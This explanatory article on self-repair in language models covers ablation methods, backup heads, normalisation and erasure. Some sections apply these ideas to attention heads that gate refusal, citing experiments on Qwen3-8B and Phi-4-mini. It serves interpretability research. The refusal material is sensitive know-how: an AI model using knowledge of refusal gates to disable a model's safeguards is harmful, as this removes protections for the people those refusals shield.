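# Self-repair in language models and what ablation can show about components that gate refusal or suppress an output

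## What is an ablation, and what makes a component a gate?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of such a model do. A researcher runs a trained model on some input, replaces one part's output with something uninformative, and compares the result with an ordinary run. The method has a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers study what an animal can no longer do after damage to one region of its brain. In AI, ablation belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

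Some of this work concerns refusal. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and several research groups have named parts of a model that seem to switch refusal on. Ablation often supplies part of the evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), for example, describes the removal of a component's output as "a clear test of necessity". If the behaviour disappears after ablation, the part was probably needed. If little changes, the part may still matter in the intact model, because later parts often change their output in the same run and restore some of the lost effect. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, a name that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took from the monster that grows new heads.

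### From text to scores

The models discussed here are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another through what they add to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

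Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its own output, so a researcher can remove one without altering the others in that layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, has 1,152 heads, and a label such as L17.H17 refers to head 17 in layer 17. An MLP layer works on each position separately, and its output is the sum of the outputs of its neurons. The small version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer.

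After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its size, then multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a final function converts them into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so studies of self-repair usually subtract the average logit first.

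Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too. If one holds the divisor in the normalisation step fixed, then for a token *t*

logit(*t*) = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ + a constant,

where c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the components at the last position and w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of *t*. Each term is one component's own contribution. The qualification about the divisor matters, because removing one component changes the size of the final vector, and with it the scale of every other term.

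### Three ways to remove a component

To ablate a component, a researcher has to replace its output with something else, because later layers take a vector of a certain length as input. The choice of replacement affects the result.

Zero ablation, the oldest and simplest variant, replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, plus a small variation that depends on the content. Later layers were trained with the constant part always present. Zero ablation removes both parts, so behaviour may break because the constant is missing, regardless of what the variation does.

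Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes what was specific to the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which compares several variants, computes a separate average for each token position over 20,000 samples.

In resample ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt. A single replacement can have odd effects of its own, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts. The choice of second prompt also determines which components the method can identify. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Swapping outputs between these identifies components that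 handle the difference between the two politicians, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, since those do the same thing in both runs. For refusal, the natural second prompt has the same form as the first but harmless content, so that the swap removes what marked the request as one to refuse and leaves grammar and topic largely unchanged.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

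An ablation can change a logit in two ways. The component's own term drops out of the sum above, and later components receive a different residual stream, so their terms change too. McGrath and colleagues distinguish these with terms from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the output when one component is altered and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change when one component is altered and every other component is held at its value in the intact model, the run with no intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "direct effect" for the component's own term in the sum. The two definitions differ only in sign if the replacement value contributes nothing to that logit.

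One would expect removal to cost at least as much as the direct effect, since the loss might also upset later components that relied on the missing output. Often it costs less. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the discrepancy:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. In their worked example a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. After resample ablation its direct effect is close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing later responded, the logit would fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.2, and the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Changes later in the run have made up three fifths of the loss.

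The sign needs care. In the table below, the second row is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows apply their formula to invented numbers.

| Direct effect before removal | Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Later changes cancel out, or there are none |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Later changes restore 0.3 of the lost support |
| +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components do worse without the head |
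| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Later changes restore 0.3 of the lost opposition |

The last two rows have the same value but opposite meanings. Rushing and Nanda call the third case downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. The fourth case is repair of a component that had been lowering the token's score.

All of this happens within one forward pass, the single sweep through the layers that produces one set of logits. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an intervention as putting a constant in place of the function that sets one variable, while leaving every other function unchanged. A later head that contributes more after an ablation is therefore computing the same function as before on a different input. If the next run has no intervention, the model behaves as it did before the ablation.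 "Repair" is therefore a loose word. Rushing and Nanda write that they first thought models were repairing themselves intentionally, then found that part of the effect was a by-product of normalisation.

### Gates, amplifiers and suppressors

The formula above concerns one token's score, but a refusal is a whole response. Refusals tend to open in a few standard ways, so the first word can serve as a proxy for the whole response. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) takes the average direction for a set of typical refusal tokens and subtracts the direction for the first meaningful token of the model's answer to a matched harmless prompt. A component's contribution along the resulting direction is its direct effect on refusing rather than answering.

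Some components matter for refusal but contribute very little along that direction. A gate is a component whose state determines whether later components produce a behaviour. Frank uses a slightly weaker definition, in which a gate's state influences whether a chain of later activity begins, but the gate need not contain the policy or determine the response alone. The later heads that strengthen the signal are amplifiers. In Qwen3-8B, the head Frank identifies as the gate contributes less than 1 per cent of the direct effect on refusal, so ranking heads by direct effect would miss it.

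This makes the definition of self-repair hard to apply to gates. If a gate's direct effect is close to zero, so is ΔDE, and the formula reduces to the change in the logit. If removing the gate silenced its amplifiers, the formula would count that as downstream breakage. If half the amplifiers then got their signal from elsewhere, the result would be a smaller breakage, and no repair. Rushing and Nanda call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation of their study. For a gate, the compensation that matters is in the indirect effect, the part of the total effect that runs through later components.

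A suppressor is easier to see in the logits. It lowers the score of an output that other components promote, so its direct effect on that output is negative. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the score of whichever token the model currently ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda call attention heads of this sort "negative components", and removing them improves performance on the task. A gate affects whether a signal starts at all, whereas amplifiers and suppressors act on a signal that is already present.

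### Four claims in one word

"This component gates refusal" can mean that removing the component stops refusal, that activating it starts refusal, that it acts upstream of the components that write the refusal into the logits, or that no other component does the same job. People who use the word often intend all four. Each claim requires different evidence, and some can be true of a component while others are false.

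The first is a claim of necessity, and it is the one that ablation tests most directly. Whether it holds depends on the kind of ablation, the set of prompts and the measure. Counting refusals is a coarse measure, because an ablation can weaken the tendency to refuse without changing whether the model refuses any given prompt. Studies also use "necessity" for a matter of degree. Frank reports a "necessity" of 3.37 per cent for the head L13.H7, the leading gate candidate in Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. This means that replacing the head's activation on the sensitive prompt with its activation on the harmless prompt removes 3.37 per cent of the difference between the two prompts on a likelihood-based score. A head can be necessary in this sense even if the model still refuses after the replacement.

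To test whether a component is sufficient for refusal, researchers insert its activation from a refused request into a run on a harmless one and check whether the model refuses. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In the first, component C produces the behaviour only if A and B are both active. Removing A stops the behaviour, so A is necessary, but activating A alone doesn't produce it. In the second, C produces the behaviour if either A or B is active, so activating A is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing while B is active. They suggest the second circuit as a way to think about backups, which are components that contribute little in the intact model and take over when another is removed.

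Passing both tests doesn't show where a component sits in the chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head passes information to a later neuron, and the neuron raises the score of the answer. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its activation already reflects the information from the head. Similarly, a component near the end of the model could be both necessary and sufficient for refusal even if it only carries the decision to refuse into the logits. Calling a component a gate means claiming that later components depend on it, so testing that claim requires measuring those components as well as the output.

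Calling a component unique can mean that nothing else does its job in the intact model, or that nothing else would do it if the component were removed. A dormant backup is compatible with the first meaning but rules out the second. A component that is necessary for refusal must be unique in the second sense but need not be in the first, because if refusal stops when the component is removed, nothing else took over, at least on those prompts and under that ablation. Being unique in the second sense does not make a component necessary for refusal, because its job may make no difference to refusal.

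An ablation that leaves the behaviour in place is therefore evidence against necessity, but much weaker evidence about the other three claims. In Frank's experiments on Phi-4-mini, L13.H7 was the strongest candidate on two separate internal tests. Blinded human raters counted refusals in 33 of 33 responses from the intact model and in 32 of 33 after an intervention on that head alone. The head may have had too little influence on the response to be a gate. But models also contain backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) counts three primary heads and eight documented backups in a small GPT-2 circuit that works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. If refusal survives the removal of a supposed gate, the number of refusals cannot show whether the component was not a gate or something else took over.

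## How well established is it that models compensate for ablated components?

Researchers have observed self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and several other model families, after interventions ranging from a single neuron to a whole attention layer. There is little doubt that it happens, but how much models compensate is much less settled. Models recovered almost all of the lost effect in some experiments and very little in others, and the amount recovered for one head can vary widely from token to token. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters and from tasks such as recalling a fact or choosing between two names, which are very different from deciding whether to refuse a request.

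### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first well-documented case of compensation comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does an easy sentence-completion task. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

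GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. "Interpretability in the Wild" introduced path patching to find the heads that write the answer. The technique takes a head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names and substitutes it into the original run, but only along routes from that head to the logits that pass through no other attention head. MLP layers on those routes can still respond, so this is a slightly broader notion of direct effect than the one Rushing and Nanda later used. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, stood out as raising the right name, and the paper called them name movers. They attended strongly to the right name and copied whatever name they attended to. When full attention to a name was simulated, that name was among a name mover's five most promoted tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an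 average head.

They then ablated all three at once to check that they had not missed any similar heads. Each head's output gave way to its average over three-name sentences from the same template, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name is right. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. (*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal under a somewhat different set-up and got a fall of about 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29.)

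Wang and colleagues ran path patching again with the three name movers still ablated and found that new heads now had a direct effect on the answer. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. This is better evidence of compensation than a small drop alone, which could also mean that the three ablated heads mattered less than the first round of path patching suggested.

Before the ablation, four of these eight heads already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two mostly copied the subject's name, which is the wrong answer. "Backup" describes the heads' role on this task, but they are not inactive before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda later noted that some of them also move names in the intact model on more general text.

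The list of backups was probably not complete either. Wang and colleagues tested their full circuit of 26 heads, including backups, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the results should have been similar. They were similar for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets where the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original value. Even in a small model they had studied closely, on a task with two possible answers, the researchers could not predict the effect of every removal from their account of which heads mattered.

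### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues guessed that models compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla and trained without dropout. They write that this disproves the hypothesis. It does show that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though dropout may still have added to the effect in GPT-2. They conjecture that components sometimes fail during ordinary training and that this has a similar effect to dropout.

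The study used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, each cut off before the answer. One prompt stops just before naming the sport Honus Wagner played. The study measured each layer's importance in two ways, by the layer's direct effect on the model's top-ranked token and by the total effect on that token of resample-ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, so ranking the layers by one would have been a bad guide to their ranking by the other.

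To see where the difference came from, they ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of each later layer before and after. When they ablated attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the top token, now lowered it less. They called the evidence from these first examples "largely anecdotal" and then repeated the procedure for every layer on every prompt.

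For each ablation they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before),

where the sum runs over the attention and MLP layers that come after the ablated one. They then fitted a straight line relating this quantity to the direct effect of the removed layer. A slope of one would mean that later layers restored exactly what the model had lost. For attention layers the slope was below one everywhere past layer 13, so on average the repair was incomplete. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, the authors put it at approximately 70 per cent of the lost logit.

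They also report that at layer 23 of 32 compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. This means that the amount of compensation closely followed the size of the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not that 92 per cent of the effect came back. At that depth, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that opposed the top token less strongly. One attention layer taking over from another, as the name "Hydra effect" suggests, accounted for more of the response when the authors removed earlier layers.

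The comparison is not very informative for the early layers, because ablating them had large total effects but their direct effects were close to zero. Gates pose the same difficulty for the definition of self-repair.

### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on factual prompts, so their results might not hold for smaller ablations or other kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda addressed both points by ablating one head at a time on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and one million tokens from The Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. For each head, they measured the average direct effect on the correct next token's logit and the average change in that logit after a resample ablation. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, on GPT-2 small and medium, and, with less text, on Llama-7B.

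For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, but many heads in the later layers also showed repair on the 2 per cent of tokens where each contributed most, across model sizes and families. Some of these heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and the MLP run in parallel. No later component can compensate for them, so the final normalisation step is the only possible source of the repair.

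These averages hide a lot of variation. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of them, L22H11 and L20H6, showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. L20H14 has a significant direct effect on some tokens, but that effect had no clear relation to how much ablating the head reduced performance. Repair sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better on a token without a head that had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda had thought that ablating single heads might give cleaner results than ablating layers, but it did not.

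There is no general correction factor for ablation results, and the 70 per cent from McGrath and colleagues should not be read as one. If models always recovered 70 per cent of an ablated component's direct effect, a researcher could divide the measured loss by 0.3 to get the component's real contribution. But Rushing and Nanda use almost the same claim, that all late heads are repaired by 70 per cent, as an example of a hypothesis their data immediately rule out. They also found it very hard to state repair as a share of the direct effect, because the direct effect is often near zero and the ratio then takes extreme values that dominate any average.

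It is uncertain how far Rushing and Nanda's findings apply to other components, because their measure covers only direct effects on one next token. They also report anecdotally that two well-known kinds of head did not seem to be repaired. Previous-token heads record at each position which token came just before it. Induction heads use that record to continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, they raise the score of "B" when "A" appears again. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may need these functions on every prompt and so dedicate particular heads to them. However, *Conditional Co-Ablation* has since found signs of backup among induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, so it now looks doubtful that these heads are an exception.

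### Does the effect depend on unnatural interventions?

Rushing and Nanda raise an objection to their own results. Ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. Because the model wasn't trained on such states, some of what looks like repair may be an erratic response to them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used a gentler intervention on newer, instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. These models are closer to the setting of refusal than GPT-2 or Pythia, which only continue text. The models had to judge short statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in only one attribute, which made one true and the other false. In each model, Ahmad et al. found one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict, and moved them step by step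 from their value on one statement to their value on its partner. This kept each neuron within a range that natural inputs produce, although a changed neuron in an otherwise unchanged layer is still an unusual combination.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions, meaning single neurons and similar fixed directions in the weights, and found that the contribution of 68 to the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the amount of signal removed. In 52 cases the change counteracted the intervention, and in 16 it added to the damage. This ratio may not hold for a model as a whole, because they had picked directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They interpret the compensation as a weakening of opposition that already existed in the intact model. Despite this compensation, moving the neurons all the way to their partner values removed between 52.7 and 56.6 per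 cent of the models' margin between right and wrong answers.

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory, provides a second piece of evidence. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, rounded the weights of selected heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers. The heads kept working, but less accurately. On the indirect object task, ten such heads together lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so about two thirds of the loss was compensated for. The rounding was deliberately crude, so the result doesn't describe a well-made compressed model. It does show that a model can compensate for heads that are damaged but still active.

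### Larger models and larger losses

Gupta and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on model size. They compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six had the same training data in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in the results. In each model, they zero-ablated heads that do the same job as the name movers in GPT-2 small. They then estimated what happens in each model when the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits in total. This is a fairer comparison than removing the top ten heads from each model, because those heads contribute different amounts in different models.

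In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the largest, it restored about 0.12, and the output was worse by the remaining 0.38. Part of the difference comes from heads that suppress the answer, because they have less suppression to lose in the larger models. Other attention heads also responded less in the larger models. In a separate test that removed about 0.8 logits, these other heads restored about 80 per cent of the loss left after the change in suppression in the 410-million-parameter model, and about 9 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter model.

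If this trend is general, ablation is more reliable in large models than the early work on GPT-2 small suggested. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, a second family of models, but they tested only one task and used zero ablation, the harshest of the usual methods. McGrath and colleagues found repair of roughly 70 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model when they applied resample ablation to whole layers on factual prompts, so size cannot be the only factor.

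Other recent experiments report losses that models clearly fail to compensate for. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zero-ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it ranked as most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 on average, against about 6 for five random heads. Mean ablation caused a similar fall of 36.3, so the choice of zero explains little of the damage. Some repair may still have occurred, because these figures measure only the loss that remained after any repair. Even so, removing a handful of heads out of many hundreds can still have a large and specific effect in a fairly recent model.

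Retrieval heads copy relevant material from earlier in the input into the answer, and which heads do this changes from one step to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) masked the heads most active at each step and found that other heads began to act as retrieval heads. With five or more heads masked, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads were among the 20 that do the most retrieval overall. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time 20 heads were masked, so the activation of new heads is not enough to show that they have preserved the behaviour.

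### Survival without repair

A behaviour can also survive an ablation when no later component changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined vision-language models on images that conflict with their general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from general knowledge. Among the examples where ablating all 21 changed the model's answer, 85.5 per cent had no single head whose removal was enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

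Ordinary redundancy is enough to explain this, though the paper discusses it as compensation. Removing a single head lowered the favoured answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, but the margin was often large enough that the answer stayed ahead. Refusal counts can hide losses in the same way. To tell a large margin apart from self-repair, a researcher has to compare the fall in the margin with the removed head's direct effect.

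Recovery from damaged inputs is even less closely related to compensation for ablated components. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts to five instruction-tuned models, the largest of which were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The models sometimes still gave the right answer. Garg and Beck rightly call this "a related but distinct problem" from compensation after an internal ablation. When a word is missing, the rest of the prompt may contain enough information for the model to answer without any component compensating for another.

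Their one experiment with ablated heads used a much smaller model, with ten attention-only layers and about four million parameters, trained on number sequences. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in a single layer, and accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over layers, stayed close to its usual level. That average could hide one layer that matters a great deal. The experiment also did not measure what the heads contributed before ablation, so it cannot show whether other layers compensated for the ablated one or the task hardly needed it.

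## How does the lost effect come back?

In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right answer on the indirect object task, then traced where the compensation came from. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that had been suppressing the right name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and changes in all other heads and MLP layers together supplied 0.51. The other 0.14 or so came from the final normalisation step, which rescaled the remaining outputs.

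These shares depend on how the components are classified. The 0.51 is a net figure for everything that Gupta and colleagues had neither removed nor classed as a suppressing head. It can include heads that took over the missing work, heads that got worse without it, and MLP neurons that opposed the answer less than before. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like taking over is itself a kind of reduced opposition. The dispute matters in practice because a researcher can measure existing opposition in the intact model, whereas a truly dormant backup would show up only after the ablation.

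### Normalisation

Part of the lost effect can come back through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual vector by a scaling factor proportional to the vector's length. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze every later component at its output in the intact model. When they let the scaling factor change, a significant part of the lost logit came back, even though the later components' outputs had not changed. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

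The simplest case is a head with no component after it, such as a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Let r be the final residual vector and w the direction that raises the score of the right token. In the intact model the logit is w·r/S. The ablation adds some vector Δh to r and changes the scaling factor to S', so the new logit is w·(r + Δh)/S'. Since w·Δh/S is the change in the head's direct effect on the original scale, ΔDE, this becomes

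new logit = (S/S') × (logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the old logit gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda's paper:

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE.

If the scaling factor stays the same, the first term is zero and the logit falls by exactly the head's direct effect. If the vector gets shorter, S/S' is greater than one and the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit. This term is a small percentage of the token's whole logit, but it can still be large compared with the head's direct effect. For a token with a logit of 15, a head whose direct effect drops from 0.5 to zero, and a ratio S/S' of 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalisation has repaired 0.29.

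Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation tends to shorten the vector because the outputs of different components are often correlated. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream, removing it shortens the sum, and a replacement from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to point the same way and restore the length. The effect should be strongest where the head strongly supports the right token, because other components probably support that token too.

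They measured the ratio for L11H2, a head in Pythia-160M that they picked because it shows the effect well. On the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded one about 91 per cent of the time after resample ablation, 99 per cent after mean ablation and always after zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. The choice of ablation mattered less for one head in GPT-2 small, where all three kinds changed the scaling factor by similar amounts.

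Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. To get the normalisation part, they subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total repair, then divided the remainder by the direct effect. They used only each head's top 2 per cent of tokens and limited each share to between zero and 100 per cent, so that extreme ratios would not dominate the average. They warn that the result indicates the effect exists but does not measure it precisely. Because of the capping, the average could partly reflect normalisation giving back more than the head's whole direct effect on 30 per cent of tokens. The paper also describes the figure in places as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

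Normalisation has little effect on which token has the highest logit. The formula for the new logit multiplies every token's score after the loss by the same positive factor, so the tokens keep the order they would have had without repair, and only the gaps between them grow. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap between two tokens that are 10 logits apart. The two names in the indirect object task are about 3.5 logits apart in GPT-2 small, so the same ratio would add only 0.07.

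The same reasoning applies to refusal. A researcher who tracks the raw logit of a typical refusal token may find much repair from normalisation, but will usually find less after subtracting the logit of an answering token. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the rescaling in the final normalisation cannot turn an answer back into a refusal.

### Erasure and its release

McGrath and colleagues call the opposition of late MLP layers to the leading token "erasure". Rushing and Nanda use a small example to explain how this produces repair. An early component P has a direct effect of x on a token's logit. A later component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. If zero ablation of P also brings N's contribution to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x. This repair comes from losing N's opposition along with P's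 support, not from another component taking over from P.

This works only if N responds to P. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component, earlier than both, could cause P to support the token and N to oppose it. Removing P would then leave N's subtraction in place, and the logit would fall by the full x. So finding two components with opposite contributions in the intact model is not enough to predict repair.

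A toy model from McGrath and colleagues separates erasure from replacement. An input u sets a component x, which equals u in the intact model, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f stands for the later components. For erasure, f = −x, so the output is zero whatever happens to x. For replacement, f is zero as long as x equals u, and becomes u if x takes any other value. Setting x to zero then leaves the output at u. In both versions the ablation changes nothing, so the total effect of x is zero. But under erasure there was never an output to preserve. If the removal of a supposed gate leaves the output unchanged, either explanation is possible: later components may have cancelled the gate's contribution all along, or something may have replaced it.

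Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to single neurons. They ablated L10H11, a head in Pythia-160M just before the last MLP layer, and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron with the largest repair. In most cases that neuron lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's score, often strongly, so measuring only the whole layer would not have shown the erasure inside it.

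A few neurons often do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the top repairing neuron made up for 10 per cent of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40 per cent of cases. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that the top few neurons could frequently add up to nearly all of the layer's net repair. They suspect that some 40 per cent of the neurons also change by small amounts that mostly cancel, while the rest hardly change. Not all of the repair is a release of erasure. In Llama-7B only the top neuron opposed the right token on average, whereas in the three smaller models they examined most of the top repairing neurons did.

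The neurons involved also change from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most for the loss of L10H11 on each prompt, no neuron appeared in more than 16 per cent of the lists. They suggest that different neurons may lower the scores of different groups of related tokens.

When later components suppress an output less, they can restore at most the amount they were suppressing. In the intact GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads reduced the right name's lead by 0.41 logits, so the 0.32 that Gupta and colleagues found restored after the ablation was most of the possible amount. In the Pythia models, the suppression was about 1.1 logits at 410 million parameters and 0.2 at 12 billion. For a loss of 0.5 logits, about 27 per cent of the loss remained after the suppression weakened in the smallest model, and nearly 90 per cent remained in the largest.

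### Backup heads and iterative inference

Release of erasure cannot easily explain why a head would support the right answer more strongly after an ablation than before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the example of head 10.6 in GPT-2 small, a documented backup name mover. In the intact model, this head attends fairly strongly to the right name from the position where the model predicts the answer, with a weight of 0.29, but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the primary name movers are ablated, it adds 0.21. A random comparison head stays near zero throughout.

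Head 10.6 was thus already attending to the right name before it contributed much. The same holds more widely in this circuit. Over 96 prompts in the intact model, a randomly chosen documented backup head would score higher on attention than a randomly chosen control head about 96 per cent of the time.

Models don't undergo ablation in ordinary use, so it is not obvious why training would produce such heads. Rushing and Nanda propose an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the error. Many components therefore do not belong to a fixed chain with one specialist for each step. Some early component writes a signal that a task, such as moving a name, needs doing. The first head able to do the task responds to the signal, does the task and probably also writes a signal that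 it is complete. Later heads with the same ability then do little. If a researcher removes the first head, the first signal is still in the stream but the completion signal is missing, so a later head does the task without any part of the model having to detect the ablation.

Some evidence comes from heads that respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda took a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less, as expected if their output signals that the task is complete. The contribution of one of these, L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, fell in proportion to how much of the output they added, at one, three and five times its original size. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both, so this supports the hypothesis only for part of the model.

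They also gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, but the substitution is equivalent to zero-ablating every component between them and can have the same side effects. Other researchers had already found that the final prediction builds up gradually over many layers and that models stay fairly accurate without the last layer, which also fits the idea of successive guesses.

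The hypothesis fits less well with tasks that only one group of heads seems to perform. Rushing and Nanda mention the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. That circuit has several dependent steps, and such circuits do not easily repeat from layer to layer. Rushing and Nanda also counted previous-token and induction heads against the hypothesis, though that evidence now looks doubtful. They suggest that some tasks may be too complex and demanding for a model to spread over several heads, and they present the whole idea as speculative. A refusal gate is one step in a longer chain, so it may have more in common with an S-inhibition head than with a name mover. If so, the hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect a backup for it.

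### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. In their account, later units respond to an earlier signal in both the intact and the ablated model, and ablation only changes the size of that signal. They tested this on the true-or-false task described earlier.

In each model they started from the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict, which they call the core. A core neuron has one activation on the true statement of a pair and another on the false one. Ahmad and colleagues placed every possible activation on a scale λ, which they call the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value for the statement in question. At λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two, where it no longer distinguishes them. If a researcher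 sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the two normal values and Δ is the partner's value minus the neuron's own.

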